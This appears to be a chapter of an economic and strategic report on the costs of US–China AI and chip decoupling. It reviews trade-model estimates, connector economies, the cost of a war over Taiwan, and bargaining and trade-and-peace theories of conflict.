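Suppose a poor country with a productivity of 1 buys 80% of its inputs at home and 20% from a rich country with a productivity of 4. Its inflow of ideas is 1.63. If it stops importing, the inflow falls by 39%, to 1. A rich country that bought 20% of its inputs from the poor one would lose 9% of its inflow if it stopped importing.

A little trade preserves much of the learning. In this model, if the poor country cuts its imports from 20% of its inputs to 5%, it loses three quarters of the imports but only half of the ideas it gained from trading. It loses the other half if it cuts the remaining imports, so the last step to a full split does the most harm per unit of trade.

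Góes and Bekkers chose the exponents to make the model's growth rates match real ones from 2004 to 2019. With a value of 0.44, average growth across regions is 3.64% a year, against an actual 3.60%. It would be 2.17% if ideas didn't spread through trade at all, and 5.04% with a value of 0.5. Because the exponents were chosen to produce the close match, it is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. Some of the growth attributed to imported ideas may come from better schools or foreign investment, in which case the model overstates what a country loses by giving up those ideas.

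### Two models of decoupling

Góes and Bekkers divided the world into ten regions and put each in a Western or an Eastern bloc according to how its members vote at the United Nations. They then simulated the world economy to 2040 with trade costs high enough to eliminate 98% of trade between the blocs. Western regions lost between 1% and 8% of their real income, and Eastern ones lost between 8% and 12%.

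Much of the loss in poor countries comes from reduced access to ideas. India, which is in the Eastern bloc in the model, loses 1–2% if technology is fixed and 7–10% if ideas travel with imports. Both ranges cover high tariffs and a near-total break. India already makes most of what it buys, so more expensive imports do limited harm, but it has a lot to learn from Western suppliers. Russia's losses are similar in both versions of the model because it is richer and buys fewer Western inputs. Productivity in the West hardly changes.

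If the blocs stop trading electronic equipment but continue all other trade, losses fall to between 0.4% and 1.9%. Góes and Bekkers conclude that a split limited to one sector might be cheap enough for governments to go through with it.

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had studied a split in technology alone two years earlier. *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues, 2021) assumes that governments nearly eliminate trade in electronics, machinery and transport equipment between rival hubs. Depending on the scenario, the hubs are China and the United States; China and the whole OECD, a club of mostly rich countries; or China, the United States and Germany. Each scenario has one version in which other countries trade freely with every hub, and another in which each must join the hub it trades with most and give up high-tech trade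 with the rest.

Cerdeiro and colleagues added up the losses from reduced trade, from workers and capital moving into less productive industries, and from reduced foreign knowledge. They estimated the knowledge loss from research spending and patent citations. Foreign research had raised labour productivity in the leading technological countries by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year between 2000 and 2013. The United States was the biggest source, but China was also important, even after the economists scaled down China's research spending because it produced relatively few international patents.

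They assumed that this knowledge stops flowing between the hubs for eight years and that productivity growth then takes three years to recover. If a country loses 0.2 percentage points of growth a year, its exporting industries end up permanently a little under 2% less productive than they would have been. With all three losses included, many economies lose around 5% of GDP in the harsher scenarios.

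The table gives the long-run change in output, in percent, from the movement of workers and capital alone.

| Hubs that separate | Must others choose? | China | United States | Germany | South Korea | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and US | No | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| China and US | Yes | −1.4 | −0.7 | −3.3 | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| China and OECD | No | −2.8 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −2.9 | +4.4 |
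| China and OECD | Yes | −3.9 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −3.0 | −0.5 |

If China and the United States separate only from each other, both lose modestly and other countries do fine. If other countries must choose a side, Germany and South Korea lose more than either China or the United States. China loses most if the OECD countries separate from it together, since only four other countries trade more with China than with the OECD as a whole. In that case, South Korea loses about ten times as large a share of its output as the United States.

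### What fragmentation has cost so far

The models describe hypothetical splits, but Bonadio, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Playing with Blocs*, measured actual changes between 2015 and 2023. They inferred the cost of trading between each pair of countries by comparing how much the two traded with what their size and distance would predict. A country counted as moving towards the American bloc if its trade had become cheaper with the United States and more expensive with China, and towards the Chinese bloc if the opposite had happened. Of 187 countries, about a quarter moved towards each bloc and half stayed unaligned.

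Trade between the blocs became more expensive, but trade within them became cheaper, and the average cost fell slightly. Bonadio and colleagues put these changes into a trade model and found that the changes had raised real income by about 0.6% in the median country and about 0.8% in unaligned countries.

This result means that fragmentation up to 2023 was mild enough for other changes to outweigh it, not that the barriers themselves did any good. If trade within each bloc would have become cheaper anyway, the world would have been better off with that improvement and no new barriers. The data end before the tariffs of 2025, which raised barriers between allies too.

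The newest estimate includes those tariffs and is worse. The World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026) estimates that current policies cost the world $213 billion to $307 billion a year, roughly 0.2–0.3% of world output, and add 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to inflation. The consultancy NERA, which did the modelling, finds that the West bears most of the cost, with growth 0.3 to 0.4 points lower, compared with about 0.1 in the East and in neutral countries.

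If East and West decoupled completely, the loss would reach $6.9 trillion, or 6.4% of world GDP. The World Economic Forum's *Economic Costs of Fragmentation Could Eclipse Those of 2008 Financial Crisis* (2025) reported that the equivalent figure in January 2025 was $5.7 trillion, or 5%. Both figures cover trade and finance of every kind, including oil, clothes and bank loans, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of a split in AI alone.

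### Countries that trade with both sides

The studies disagree most sharply about neutral countries. In the World Economic Forum's severe case, neutral countries lose 10.7% of their output, more than either bloc. But Serfaty and Stumpner (2026), in *Geoeconomic Fragmentation in a Multi-Country GVC Model*, find that they typically gain from decoupling.

The difference probably comes from whether unaligned countries can stay neutral. In the most extreme case of the Forum's 2025 study, they had to trade exclusively with their most important partner, according to Rediff's *Global Fragmentation*. A country that can keep trading with everyone picks up business that the rivals no longer do with each other. In the IMF's figures for a split between China and the OECD, Malaysia gains 4.4% if it can trade with both and loses 0.5% if it can't.

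When exporters face restrictions, they move production to third countries that face fewer, which economists call connector economies. *Changing Global Linkages* (Gopinath, Gourinchas and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a decade of trade and investment data. *Connector Economies in a Fragmenting World* (2025) finds that investment between distant blocs fell by 30% relative to investment within blocs after early 2022, while investment involving connectors kept pace. The connectors that gained most had strong manufacturing, indirect access to big markets, or close geographical, cultural or political ties to the major rivals.

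*AI in a Fragmenting World* (Eichengreen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines the economic effects of fragmentation in AI, with particular attention to the Middle East, North Africa and nearby countries. A few economies do most frontier AI research, and the rest benefit by supplying parts or adopting the results. Fragmentation slows adoption by making equipment more expensive, restricting data, dividing up digital services and discouraging cross-border investment. But a country that keeps links to several technology hubs can gain some of the diverted business, and may end up better off than it would have been without fragmentation. To do so, it must also lower its own barriers to AI-related trade and train people to use the technology.

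These gains may not last. *Demystifying Trade Patterns In A Fragmenting World* (Schulze and Xin, 2025) examines six countries and finds clear signs of a benefit only in Vietnam, which was producing more of its exports' content itself instead of relabelling Chinese goods. Schulze and Xin expect every country to lose from fragmentation in the long run, and connectors to become more vulnerable to it.

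A hub can also refuse to let a connector serve both sides, as Washington did in November 2026 when it restricted Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia. Serfaty and Stumpner note that blocs are unstable because members would do better as neutrals. The more countries gain from neutrality, the more reason Washington and Beijing have to make it difficult. A government in Kuala Lumpur or Abu Dhabi that builds its AI plans on access to both sides is therefore betting partly that Washington and Beijing will keep allowing it.

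### Why the estimates differ so much

| Study | What changes | Countries outside the blocs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Góes and Bekkers | Nearly all trade between blocs ends | None, as every region joins a bloc | Losses of 1–12% by region |
| Góes and Bekkers | Only electronics trade ends | None | Losses of 0.4–1.9% |
| Cerdeiro and colleagues | High-tech trade between hubs ends | Free to trade, or forced to choose | About 5% for many economies in harsher cases |
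| World Economic Forum, severe case | East and West decouple fully | Lose the most | 6.4% of world GDP |
| World Economic Forum, current policies | Barriers up to early 2026 | Can trade with both | About 0.2–0.3% of world GDP |
| Bonadio and colleagues | Trade costs as they moved, 2015–2023 | About half of all countries | Median gain of 0.6% |

Estimates differ mainly because they assume different amounts of trade would end. Ending all trade between the blocs costs several times as much as ending trade in electronics alone. Even the electronics scenario goes well beyond the present split, because it bans trade in phones and televisions as well as AI processors.

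The studies also sort countries into blocs differently. Góes and Bekkers use UN votes, which place India in the Eastern bloc, while Bonadio and colleagues use trade costs, which place it in the American one. When Góes and Bekkers moved Latin America from the Western bloc to the Eastern one, its losses more than doubled, so India's would presumably shrink if it moved the other way. Cerdeiro and colleagues place Japan in China's bloc because China is its main trading partner. Japan would almost certainly side with the United States, its ally, so the forced-choice figures for Japan, and perhaps for other American allies, describe an unlikely scenario.

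Assumptions about how easily buyers can switch suppliers can matter as much as geography. Cerdeiro and colleagues use an elasticity of 2.6 for electronics and machinery, while Góes and Bekkers use 7.8 for electronic equipment. In the simple formula above, a country that buys 80% at home would lose 8.2% of its income with the lower number and 2.8% with the higher. The lower number seems more realistic for leading-edge AI chips, since Chinese buyers have struggled to replace Nvidia. The higher one may suit ordinary electronics, which many countries make.

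The studies' percentages also cover different periods. Góes and Bekkers report the total income lost up to 2040 as a share of all income earned over that period. If a country's annual loss grew steadily from zero to 14%, they would report about 7%. Cerdeiro and colleagues report how far output is below the IMF's October 2020 forecast in individual years, over about a decade.

No study models the partial split of December 2026, but the closest cases give a rough ceiling on its cost. The electronics-only split costs no economy more than 1.9% of GDP. In a high-tech break between China and the United States alone, moving workers and capital costs China 0.6% and the United States 0.4%, before counting lost trade and knowledge. Both cases cut off far more goods than the chip controls do, so the present split probably costs each country well under 1% of GDP a year through the channels these models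 include.

### AI that speeds up research

None of these decoupling estimates allows for AI that does research. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports on an IMF workshop where participants discussed three ways AI could raise growth: by automating tasks, by making people better at the tasks they keep, and by speeding up research itself. If AI helps improve AI, the feedback could be modest or explosive, depending on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Energy shortages and work that requires a human presence could hold back the wider economy even if research advanced quickly.

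If a split means that one bloc gets the same AI as the leader, only later, its loss is roughly the delay multiplied by the growth that AI adds each year. In Anthropic's scenario of strict controls, China is up to two years behind. If AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth, a two-year delay leaves China about 1% poorer than it would have been. If AI adds five points, the same delay costs about 10%, which is as much as the highest estimates of the cost of ending all trade. The loss keeps growing if the lagging bloc falls further behind every year.

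The existing models would miss most of this even with updated data. Góes and Bekkers weight each source of ideas by how much a company spends on it. A drug company may spend a tiny part of its budget on computing, so the model would predict that losing advanced chips would do little harm to its research. That prediction would be badly wrong if AI were finding many of the company's new drugs.

Other considerations point towards smaller losses. In Góes and Bekkers' model, ideas spread through imported goods, but open-weight AI models and research papers can cross borders that are closed to chips. A country with good AI might also work out for itself what it used to learn from foreign suppliers. "Separate Silos", written by American intelligence analysts, reflects similar thinking in giving AI a part in making separate blocs viable.

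Some of the gap between what rich and poor countries gain from AI would exist without decoupling. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) projects that rich countries will gain more than poor ones even if poor countries get better access to data and technology. Attributing the whole gap to export controls would therefore overstate their cost.

Published estimates probably still understate the losses for countries cut off from the best AI, and the faster AI improves research, the larger the understatement. It is less clear whether the leading bloc would gain or lose overall. It would lose Chinese research and, in a full split, Chinese open-weight models, but it would keep the strongest systems, and its companies might win customers who now buy from China.

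### The loss as the price of security

Supporters of decoupling can accept all these numbers and still argue that lower GDP alone is no reason to reject export controls, because the models give no value to the security a country gets in return. Cerdeiro and colleagues say that governments' reasons for decoupling have been mostly non-economic, such as national security and data privacy. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Interconnections in a Fragmenting Global Economy* describes American aims as keeping a lead in technologies with military uses, including advanced chips and AI, and responding to China's rise as a military power.

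Comparing the controls to a fire brigade is fair, but protection can cost more than it is worth. Suppose a set of controls costs a country 0.4% of its output each year and is meant to prevent a disaster that would destroy 20% of one year's output. The controls are worth having if they reduce the annual chance of that disaster by more than two percentage points. If they cost 6.4% instead, they must reduce it by more than 32 points, which is possible only if the chance without them was above 32% a year.

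The security argument is therefore much stronger for narrow controls than for broad ones. Full decoupling would reduce growth nearly ten times as much as restrictions on sensitive sectors alone, according to the Forum's 2025 modelling, reported by Lokmat Times. Supporters of broader measures would have to show that cutting off trade in cars and clothing brings much more safety than cutting off trade in AI chips.

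Some supporters also care about relative losses. In a split between China and the OECD, China loses about ten times as large a share of its output as the United States, which looks worthwhile to anyone who thinks a poorer China is less dangerous. But South Korea loses nearly as much as China, and it may not value a weaker China as highly as Washington does. Neutral countries that have to choose a side would also lose output, to guard against a threat that many of them don't see.

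Beijing can make the same argument from its side. If it expects to lose access to foreign chips, making its own is a form of insurance, even if they are worse and cost more. Both governments can then regard their losses as worthwhile, and neither will stop because of a larger estimate of the economic damage unless it also changes their view of the danger.

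## How decoupling changes the economic cost of war

Two countries that have already stopped trading have less to lose by fighting, so decoupling lowers part of the cost of a war between the United States and China. Scholars disagree about whether this makes war more likely. The US–China war that analysts study most is one over Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims as its territory. Taiwan complicates the question because both countries depend on its chip factories, and a US–China split does not reduce the American dependence.

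### What a war over Taiwan would cost

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a US–China war over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global GDP. A year-long Chinese blockade without a war would cost 5.3% of global GDP. Bloomberg's January 2024 estimates, reprinted in The Day as *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, had similar global totals.

| First-year change in GDP, % | War, 2024 edition | War, 2026 edition | Blockade, 2024 edition | Blockade, 2026 edition |
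|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | −10.2 | −9.6 | −5.0 | −5.3 |
| Taiwan | −40 | −40 | −12.2 | −12.5 |
| China | −16.7 | −11 | −8.9 | −8.9 |
| United States | −6.7 | −6.6 | −3.3 | −3.2 |

In the 2026 war scenario, several economies outside the conflict would lose a larger share of GDP than the United States: South Korea 23%, Japan 14.7%, the EU 10.9% and India 8%. The scenario's figure for Taiwan is an assumption based on losses in other modern wars.

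The analysts added up the damage from missing chips, broken trade and financial panic. For chips, they started with Taiwan's share of world production capacity, which is 62% for the most advanced logic chips (those that process data rather than store it) and 31% for less advanced ones. They assumed that a factory can't finish a product without the right chip, so a blockade would cut output of smartphones and other advanced electronics by 60%, and of cars and home electronics by 30%. In a war, China would also stop exporting its own older chips, and factories elsewhere would lose Taiwanese materials and packaging, so the cuts outside China would rise to 75% and 65%. Chinese manufacturers would face a shortfall of only 30%, because they would keep the chips that China stopped exporting.

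The industries that use chips directly account for 5.3% of world output, so even a complete halt there couldn't produce a 9.6% loss. Their suppliers, such as the steelmakers that sell to car plants, suffer too. The war scenario also ends all US–China trade, puts 50% tariffs between China and America's allies, and disrupts ports across East Asia. It includes a financial shock about as large as the jump in market volatility after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

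Losing chip supplies does the most damage, according to the 2024 edition. Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* reports losses of 15.5% for semiconductors, 6% for trade and 1.5% for finance. These are almost certainly the amounts each contributes to South Korea's 23% loss, since they add up to exactly that figure, although the newspaper presents them as declines by industry. If so, chips account for two thirds of the damage, trade for about a quarter and finance for the rest. Chips may matter less in countries that make fewer electronics.

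These shares may overstate how much a country would save if one kind of damage disappeared. In the 2026 edition, the analysts count only the larger loss when an industry suffers from both missing chips and lost exports. A car industry that has no chips loses nothing more when its foreign customers also disappear. If South Korea had no trade left to lose, its total loss would therefore probably fall by less than six points.

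Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, which came out in 2022, also gives chips about two thirds of the total, though it measures something different. It counts the economic activity that a blockade would put at risk in a year:

- **Companies that use Taiwanese chips:** $1.6 trillion of revenue
- **Taiwan's other trade:** $565 billion
- **China's trade with the world:** $270 billion that would fail because banks stopped financing it

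Rhodium Group's total of about $2.4 trillion isn't comparable with Bloomberg Economics' $10.6 trillion, because a phone maker's revenue includes what it pays for parts and so is much larger than its contribution to GDP. But Rhodium left out sanctions, fighting and most knock-on effects. It later studied sanctions with the Atlantic Council, and Magnier reported in the South China Morning Post that a full set of G7 sanctions on China would cost the world $3 trillion.

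None of these totals separates the most advanced chips from older ones. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* points out that older chips go into cars, industrial equipment and weapons. Replacing only Taiwan's AI processors would therefore leave much of the damage in place.

A war would do much of its financial damage whether or not governments imposed sanctions. *Scared Strait*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, argues that markets would react far more strongly to a war than to any financial sanctions. It expects factories and shops to suffer later, and mainly if there is a blockade or combat. Bloomberg Economics thinks chip inventories would run out within weeks of a blockade.

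All these estimates are uncertain, and Stimson Center's *Would Anyone "Win" a Taiwan Conflict?* calls such figures inherently speculative. Bloomberg Economics' estimate of the world loss would rise above 15% if production stopped in every industry that uses chips, and would fall if companies had large stockpiles. Its model assumes a year of disruption, though its analysts think the fighting might last only a few months. The model excludes nuclear weapons, a Chinese embargo on minerals and a collapse in AI investment. There are fewer independent estimates than the number of citations suggests, because both Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) and USIP's *Costly Conflict* repeat Bloomberg Economics' figures.

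Bloomberg Economics' estimate of China's loss in a war fell from 16.7% to 11% between the two editions. China's growing output of older chips may explain some of the fall, but the two editions are poor evidence that decoupling had any larger effect. Bloomberg Economics also changed its method for trade and replaced data from 2018 with data from 2022, and its estimate of China's loss in a blockade didn't change.

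### The range of settlements that beat fighting

War destroys things that both sides would like to keep, so both could do better by agreeing beforehand on whatever the war would have decided. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why governments sometimes fail to reach such an agreement, and its answer has become the standard way to think about the cost of war.

In his example, two people must divide $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each person ($50 on average, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

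In a war between countries A and B, A wins with probability *p*, and each side's cost is measured as a fraction of the value of what they are fighting over. A prefers a settlement to war if its share is more than *p* minus A's cost. B prefers a settlement if A's share is less than *p* plus B's cost. The distance between these limits is the sum of the two costs. The table uses invented numbers, with *p* set at 0.6.

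| Situation | A's cost | B's cost | Shares for A that both prefer to war | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before decoupling | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.45 to 0.70 | 0.25 |
| War becomes cheaper for A only | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.52 to 0.70 | 0.18 |
| War becomes cheaper for B only | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.45 to 0.66 | 0.21 |
| War becomes cheaper for both | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.52 to 0.66 | 0.14 |

A narrower range of acceptable settlements doesn't by itself cause war. As long as fighting costs both sides something, some settlement is better for both than war. If only one side's costs fall, that side can demand more, and the other may agree rather than fight.

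But a narrow range leaves less room for error. Suppose A currently has a share of 0.50, which it preferred to war before decoupling but would rather fight than accept afterwards. B could prevent the war by conceding another 0.03, but would do so only if it believed that A's position had really changed. A would claim this even if it were bluffing, so B has reason to doubt it. Fearon calls this problem private information with an incentive to misrepresent it, and considers it one of the two main reasons rational governments fight. The other is that neither side can bind itself to keep a promise.

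Disagreement about who would win has a similar effect. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts A's chance at 0.5, then at the original costs A wants at least 0.55 and B will concede up to 0.60, so they can still agree. At the lower costs, A wants at least 0.62 and B will concede only up to 0.56, so they can't. A peaceful agreement is possible only if the gap between their estimates is smaller than the sum of their costs. Decoupling may therefore make agreement harder both by lowering those costs and by making it harder for each side to judge the other's strength.

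The costs in the model are relative to what the winner gains, so Bloomberg Economics' percentages can't be used in it directly. If AI made control of Taiwan twice as valuable to a government, that government's cost of war in the model would halve, even though the war would be just as destructive. War also has costs that aren't economic. *If China Attacks Taiwan*, a Rhodium Group study with the German Marshall Fund, examines a failed invasion in which China loses about 100,000 military personnel. Changes in trade policy would not affect those losses. The study also warns that a Chinese leader might accept enormous losses if he thought Taiwan was about to separate permanently.

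Powell (2006) argues that when an issue seems impossible to divide, as some would say of sovereignty over Taiwan, the underlying problem is commitment. Taiwan's present status is an intermediate arrangement, and governments could design others, but each side would have to trust the other not to use a concession as a step towards the next demand.

The model can't predict when a particular war will start. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that the final trigger for fighting between two governments is close to random. A narrower bargaining range is still a reason to worry about crises.

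### Does trade keep the peace?

The traditional liberal view is that trade prevents war by making it more expensive, which in the model widens the range of acceptable settlements. Many statistical studies find that countries that trade more with each other fight less, though some find the opposite. The results are hard to interpret because countries that expect to fight also tend to trade less, so peace may cause trade as much as the reverse. Trade can also make war more expensive for one side than for the other. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) notes the argument that the side for which war is less expensive may then be more willing to escalate, which would leave the overall effect of trade unclear.

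*Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) adds trade to a bargaining model like Fearon's, in which each side has private information about how it would fare in a war. The chance that a dispute ends in a settlement rises with the square of the total cost of war, so halving the cost would cut that chance by three quarters, all else equal. In the model, trade between two countries raises the cost of a war between them, but trade with everyone else lowers it, because each can replace what it used to buy from the other.

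"Make Trade Not War?" studies military conflicts between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000, counting displays of force as well as wars. Among countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, the growth of world trade between 1970 and 2000 raised the probability of conflict by 21%. Returning trade between the two countries to its 1970 level would have raised the probability by 8%, whereas returning their trade with the rest of the world to its 1970 level would have cut it by about 24%.

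To check that trade itself was changing the risk of war, Martin and colleagues looked for changes in trade that were unrelated to a country's disputes. One was the tariff cuts that European countries gave to poor countries from 1971, which increased those countries' trade with the world regardless of their relations with neighbours. The main results held. The effect of trade with many partners was robust across the tests, but the evidence that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely was statistically weaker.

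The study fits the US–China case only loosely. The effects were extremely small for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart, and Washington and Beijing are about 11,000 kilometres apart. However, the dispute over Taiwan is local, and Martin and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest in local disputes.

China's exports to Europe and Japan would make a war with the United States cheaper for China if Europe and Japan kept buying, but more expensive if they joined American sanctions. Bloomberg Economics assumes they would join. By this logic, European trade with China helps deter a war only if Beijing expects Europe to cut it off.

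In the realist view, dependence is a weakness that other governments exploit and that a state may use force to escape. The review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* finds considerable evidence for both the liberal and the realist views. Recent US–China relations support the realist claim that governments exploit dependence. In Foreign Press' *How the US-China Race Shifted from Tariffs to Chokepoints*, the political scientist Evan Medeiros describes the 2025 trade war as a “race for leverage” that exposed both countries' weaknesses. But both sides used that leverage to obtain a truce at Busan, so the episode does not show that such pressure leads to war.

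Dale Copeland tries to reconcile the two views in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argues that leaders care more about how much they expect to trade in the future than about how much they trade now. Dependence gives a country good reason to stay at peace if it expects trade to continue. But if the country expects to lose its markets and materials, dependence gives it a reason to start a crisis before it grows weaker.

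Copeland's best-known case is Japan in 1941. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off supplies that summer. Japanese leaders expected their navy to run out of fuel, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor and the oil-producing colonies in South-East Asia. The amount of trade before the embargo would have suggested peace. But the embargo was a response to Japan's war in China and its occupation of Indochina, so it can't fully explain the attacks.

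Gartzke, another political scientist, thinks Copeland has assembled an impressive amount of evidence, but that ambiguities in his theory and method make it hard to draw conclusions from it. Expectations are also hard to measure, and a historian who knows that a war followed can nearly always find a leader who was pessimistic about trade. Hu (2021), of Peking University, points out that the theory assumes states mainly want security, rather than honour or social unity. This fits Taiwan badly, because the Chinese government treats unification as a national mission and has tied its legitimacy to it.

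Still, on Copeland's account, the danger comes less from trade already lost than from the belief that much more will be lost, which trade figures don't show. China and the United States traded heavily throughout 2026, but China suspended its mineral controls for only two months at a time, and Washington restricted rented chips days before a summit. Copeland discusses tariffs, technology controls and rare earths in the podcast *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War*.

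### The silicon shield

Many people think Taiwan's chip factories protect the island, because China would damage its own industry by stopping them and other countries would have a strong reason to defend them. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the name “silicon shield” for this idea in a 2001 book.

The economic part of the argument is sound. Even without a war, a blockade would cost China nearly 9% of its GDP, mostly because of lost chip supplies. TSMC makes most of the processors that the Chinese phone companies Xiaomi, Vivo, Oppo and Honor buy from Qualcomm and MediaTek. According to Chatham House, companies can't readily stockpile or replace chips as they can oil, because a different chip may require new software and a new certificate.

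It is much harder to show that the cost of losing TSMC's chips has deterred China from invading Taiwan. China didn't invade in the nearly four decades between 1949 and TSMC's founding in 1987, so the absence of an invasion since then proves little. Chatham House reports that China has been increasing its military pressure and using exercises to rehearse a blockade, in the same years that TSMC became indispensable. If that cost does deter an invasion, it has not prevented this coercion.

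Chinese self-sufficiency weakens the shield because the more chips China makes itself, the less it would lose if a war stopped production in Taiwan. Huawei's mostly domestic supply chain already gives it some protection in Bloomberg Economics' war scenario. American export controls have a similar effect. A war wouldn't deprive Chinese laboratories of processors they already can't buy, so the controls give Beijing less reason to keep Taiwan's fabs running.

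Even if China is protected from a shortage of Taiwanese chips, it still depends on other foreign suppliers. Huawei needs foreign memory for many of its best processors, and SMIC needs foreign tools and parts. A war would probably end those supplies as well, so Chinese AI companies would be short of chips for longer than a comparison with TSMC alone suggests.

The silicon shield also depends on American willingness to defend Taiwan, which new American and European fabs would affect in two opposite ways. The United States would lose fewer chips during a war, and in Fearon's model this lower cost of war makes it less willing to concede. But Taiwan would also become less valuable to the United States, so the cost of defending it would rise relative to the stakes. Taiwanese critics of moving production abroad worry about this second effect. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the American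 interest in Taiwan is about chips and how much is about allies, sea lanes and the survival of a democracy.

For now both effects are limited because the new fabs can't replace Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing Taiwanese chips would put up to 1.9 million German cars at risk in 2026, falling to about a million in 2030 as more advanced production opens in the United States and Europe. Chatham House expects alternative supplies to take decades. TSMC and three European companies are building a €10 billion plant in Dresden, but it will make older kinds of chip, mostly for cars and factories. An American fab that sends its chips to Taiwan for packaging would also have to stop if work there stopped.

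### Whether denial gives a motive to strike

A captured chip factory would be of little use to a country without access to advanced chips, though such a country might want to seize one. The factory would need spare parts, chemicals, software and maintenance from companies in several countries that would refuse to supply it, and its engineers may have fled. Japan could capture oilfields in 1941 and get them pumping again, but nobody can run a leading chip factory for long without those suppliers and engineers. Bloomberg Economics notes that even if Taiwan accepted unification peacefully, Washington might extend its export controls to the island.

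Destroying the fabs makes more sense for a government that cares about relative strength. If TSMC's plants stopped, the United States would lose most of its new AI chips, while China would lose few. The better the export controls work, the more one-sided this loss becomes. Denying China chips therefore weakens one of its reasons for leaving the fabs undamaged in a war that started over something else, though it gives China little motive to seize Taiwan.

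Even so, the strike would be a slow way to catch up. The United States has roughly ten times as much AI computing power as China, and even with no new American chips, Huawei would need nearly 40 years to close that gap at its 2026 rate of production. The actual time would be far shorter, because Huawei's output is growing and American chips would wear out, but it would still be years. A government that feared its rival was months away from a decisive AI system would gain almost nothing by bombing factories, since the chips already in data centres would keep running. Sabotaging data centres, which some strategists have proposed, would suit such a government better.

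The damage would also hurt China's phone and car industries and its exports. Its leaders would accept that only if they valued reducing America's lead more than a large part of their own economy, and there is no good public evidence that they do. The fabs could also stop without anyone targeting them. Bloomberg Economics points out that many military targets in Taiwan are close to important industrial sites, and that cyberattacks could cut off the power.

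Taiwan or the United States might destroy the fabs to keep them from China. In 2021 two American academics, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed in a US Army journal that Taiwan threaten to do this to deter an invasion. The threat relies on the same Chinese dependence as the silicon shield, so it becomes a weaker deterrent as that dependence declines. Carrying it out would also wreck Taiwan's own economy, so Beijing might doubt that Taiwan would do it.

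### The reference states and the passage between them

The three reference states describe only trade in AI technology, so trade in cars, clothing and food could continue even in a full split. The table compares what each country's technology industries would lose in a war over Taiwan.

| State | China would lose | The United States would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Managed interdependence | Most Taiwanese chips, including many for AI | Taiwanese chips, Chinese minerals and components |
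| Partial split | Taiwanese chips for phones and computers, but few for AI | The same |
| Full split | Very little, since it would already be without them | Taiwanese chips, unless other countries could make them |

A full split would reduce China's losses from a war much more than America's. The United States would still depend on Taiwan after cutting every technology link with China, and only new fabs elsewhere would change that. The illustration in which both sides' costs fall by about the same proportion is therefore too simple. Actual policy in 2026 reduces China's dependence on Taiwanese AI chips quickly and American dependence slowly.

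A country that decouples in advance has less trade to lose in a war, but it forgoes the gains from that trade in every year of peace. Economic ties outside technology would also keep war expensive. Rhodium Group and the Atlantic Council's *Retaliation and Resilience* finds that China is becoming better able to withstand sanctions, but that a round of sanctions and retaliation would still be very costly for China, the G7 and the world. The Duke Center for International Development expects even a blockade to cause economic turmoil in distant commodity producers such as Chile and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

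The theories differ on when the risk of war is greatest. If trade keeps the peace by making war expensive, the risk rises steadily as the two countries move from managed interdependence to a full split. If Copeland is right, the risk peaks before the split is complete, when a country still depends heavily on trade with the other side but expects to be cut off soon. It falls after the split because there is no trade left to lose.

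Fearon's model gives another reason to worry about the transition. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 0.6 today but will fall to 0.4 in five years. At the original costs, both sides prefer peace if A's share is between 0.45 and 0.70 today, or between 0.25 and 0.50 in five years. A settlement that gives A 0.48 would last the whole time. At the lower costs, the ranges are 0.52 to 0.66 and 0.32 to 0.46, which don't overlap. In five years, B would rather fight than keep any settlement that A would accept today. B can promise to honour the settlement, but no court can enforce that promise, so A may decide to fight while it is stronger.

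Either government might think it is in A's position. Chinese leaders can see the American lead in computing power growing and may believe that AI will turn that lead into military power. American leaders can see China building ships and missiles faster than the United States can, and Bloomberg Economics expects China to have the larger submarine fleet by 2030–2035. If both governments expect their position to weaken over time, the situation is worse than the simple model implies.

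The economic cost of a war to each side depends partly on who can do without Taiwan's chips first. If China can do so before other countries can replace them, a blockade would for a time hurt the United States and its allies badly and China much less. If new fabs abroad are ready first, the United States will be harder to pressure, but Taiwan may worry that the United States has less reason to defend it. Neither supply chain can change quickly, so both governments have time to adjust, but the transition will last many years.

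Governments can influence expectations faster than they can build factories. A control that takes effect without warning, or a suspension that lasts only two months, gives the other side reason to prepare for worse. Washington could keep most of the advantage it wants from its chip controls while stating which civilian products it won't restrict, and Beijing could do the same for minerals by extending its suspensions for a year or more. These promises wouldn't be enforceable, and each side has broken similar understandings before. But if Copeland is right, even a modest increase in confidence about future trade would reduce the incentive to act early, and the promises would require smaller concessions than giving up the controls.
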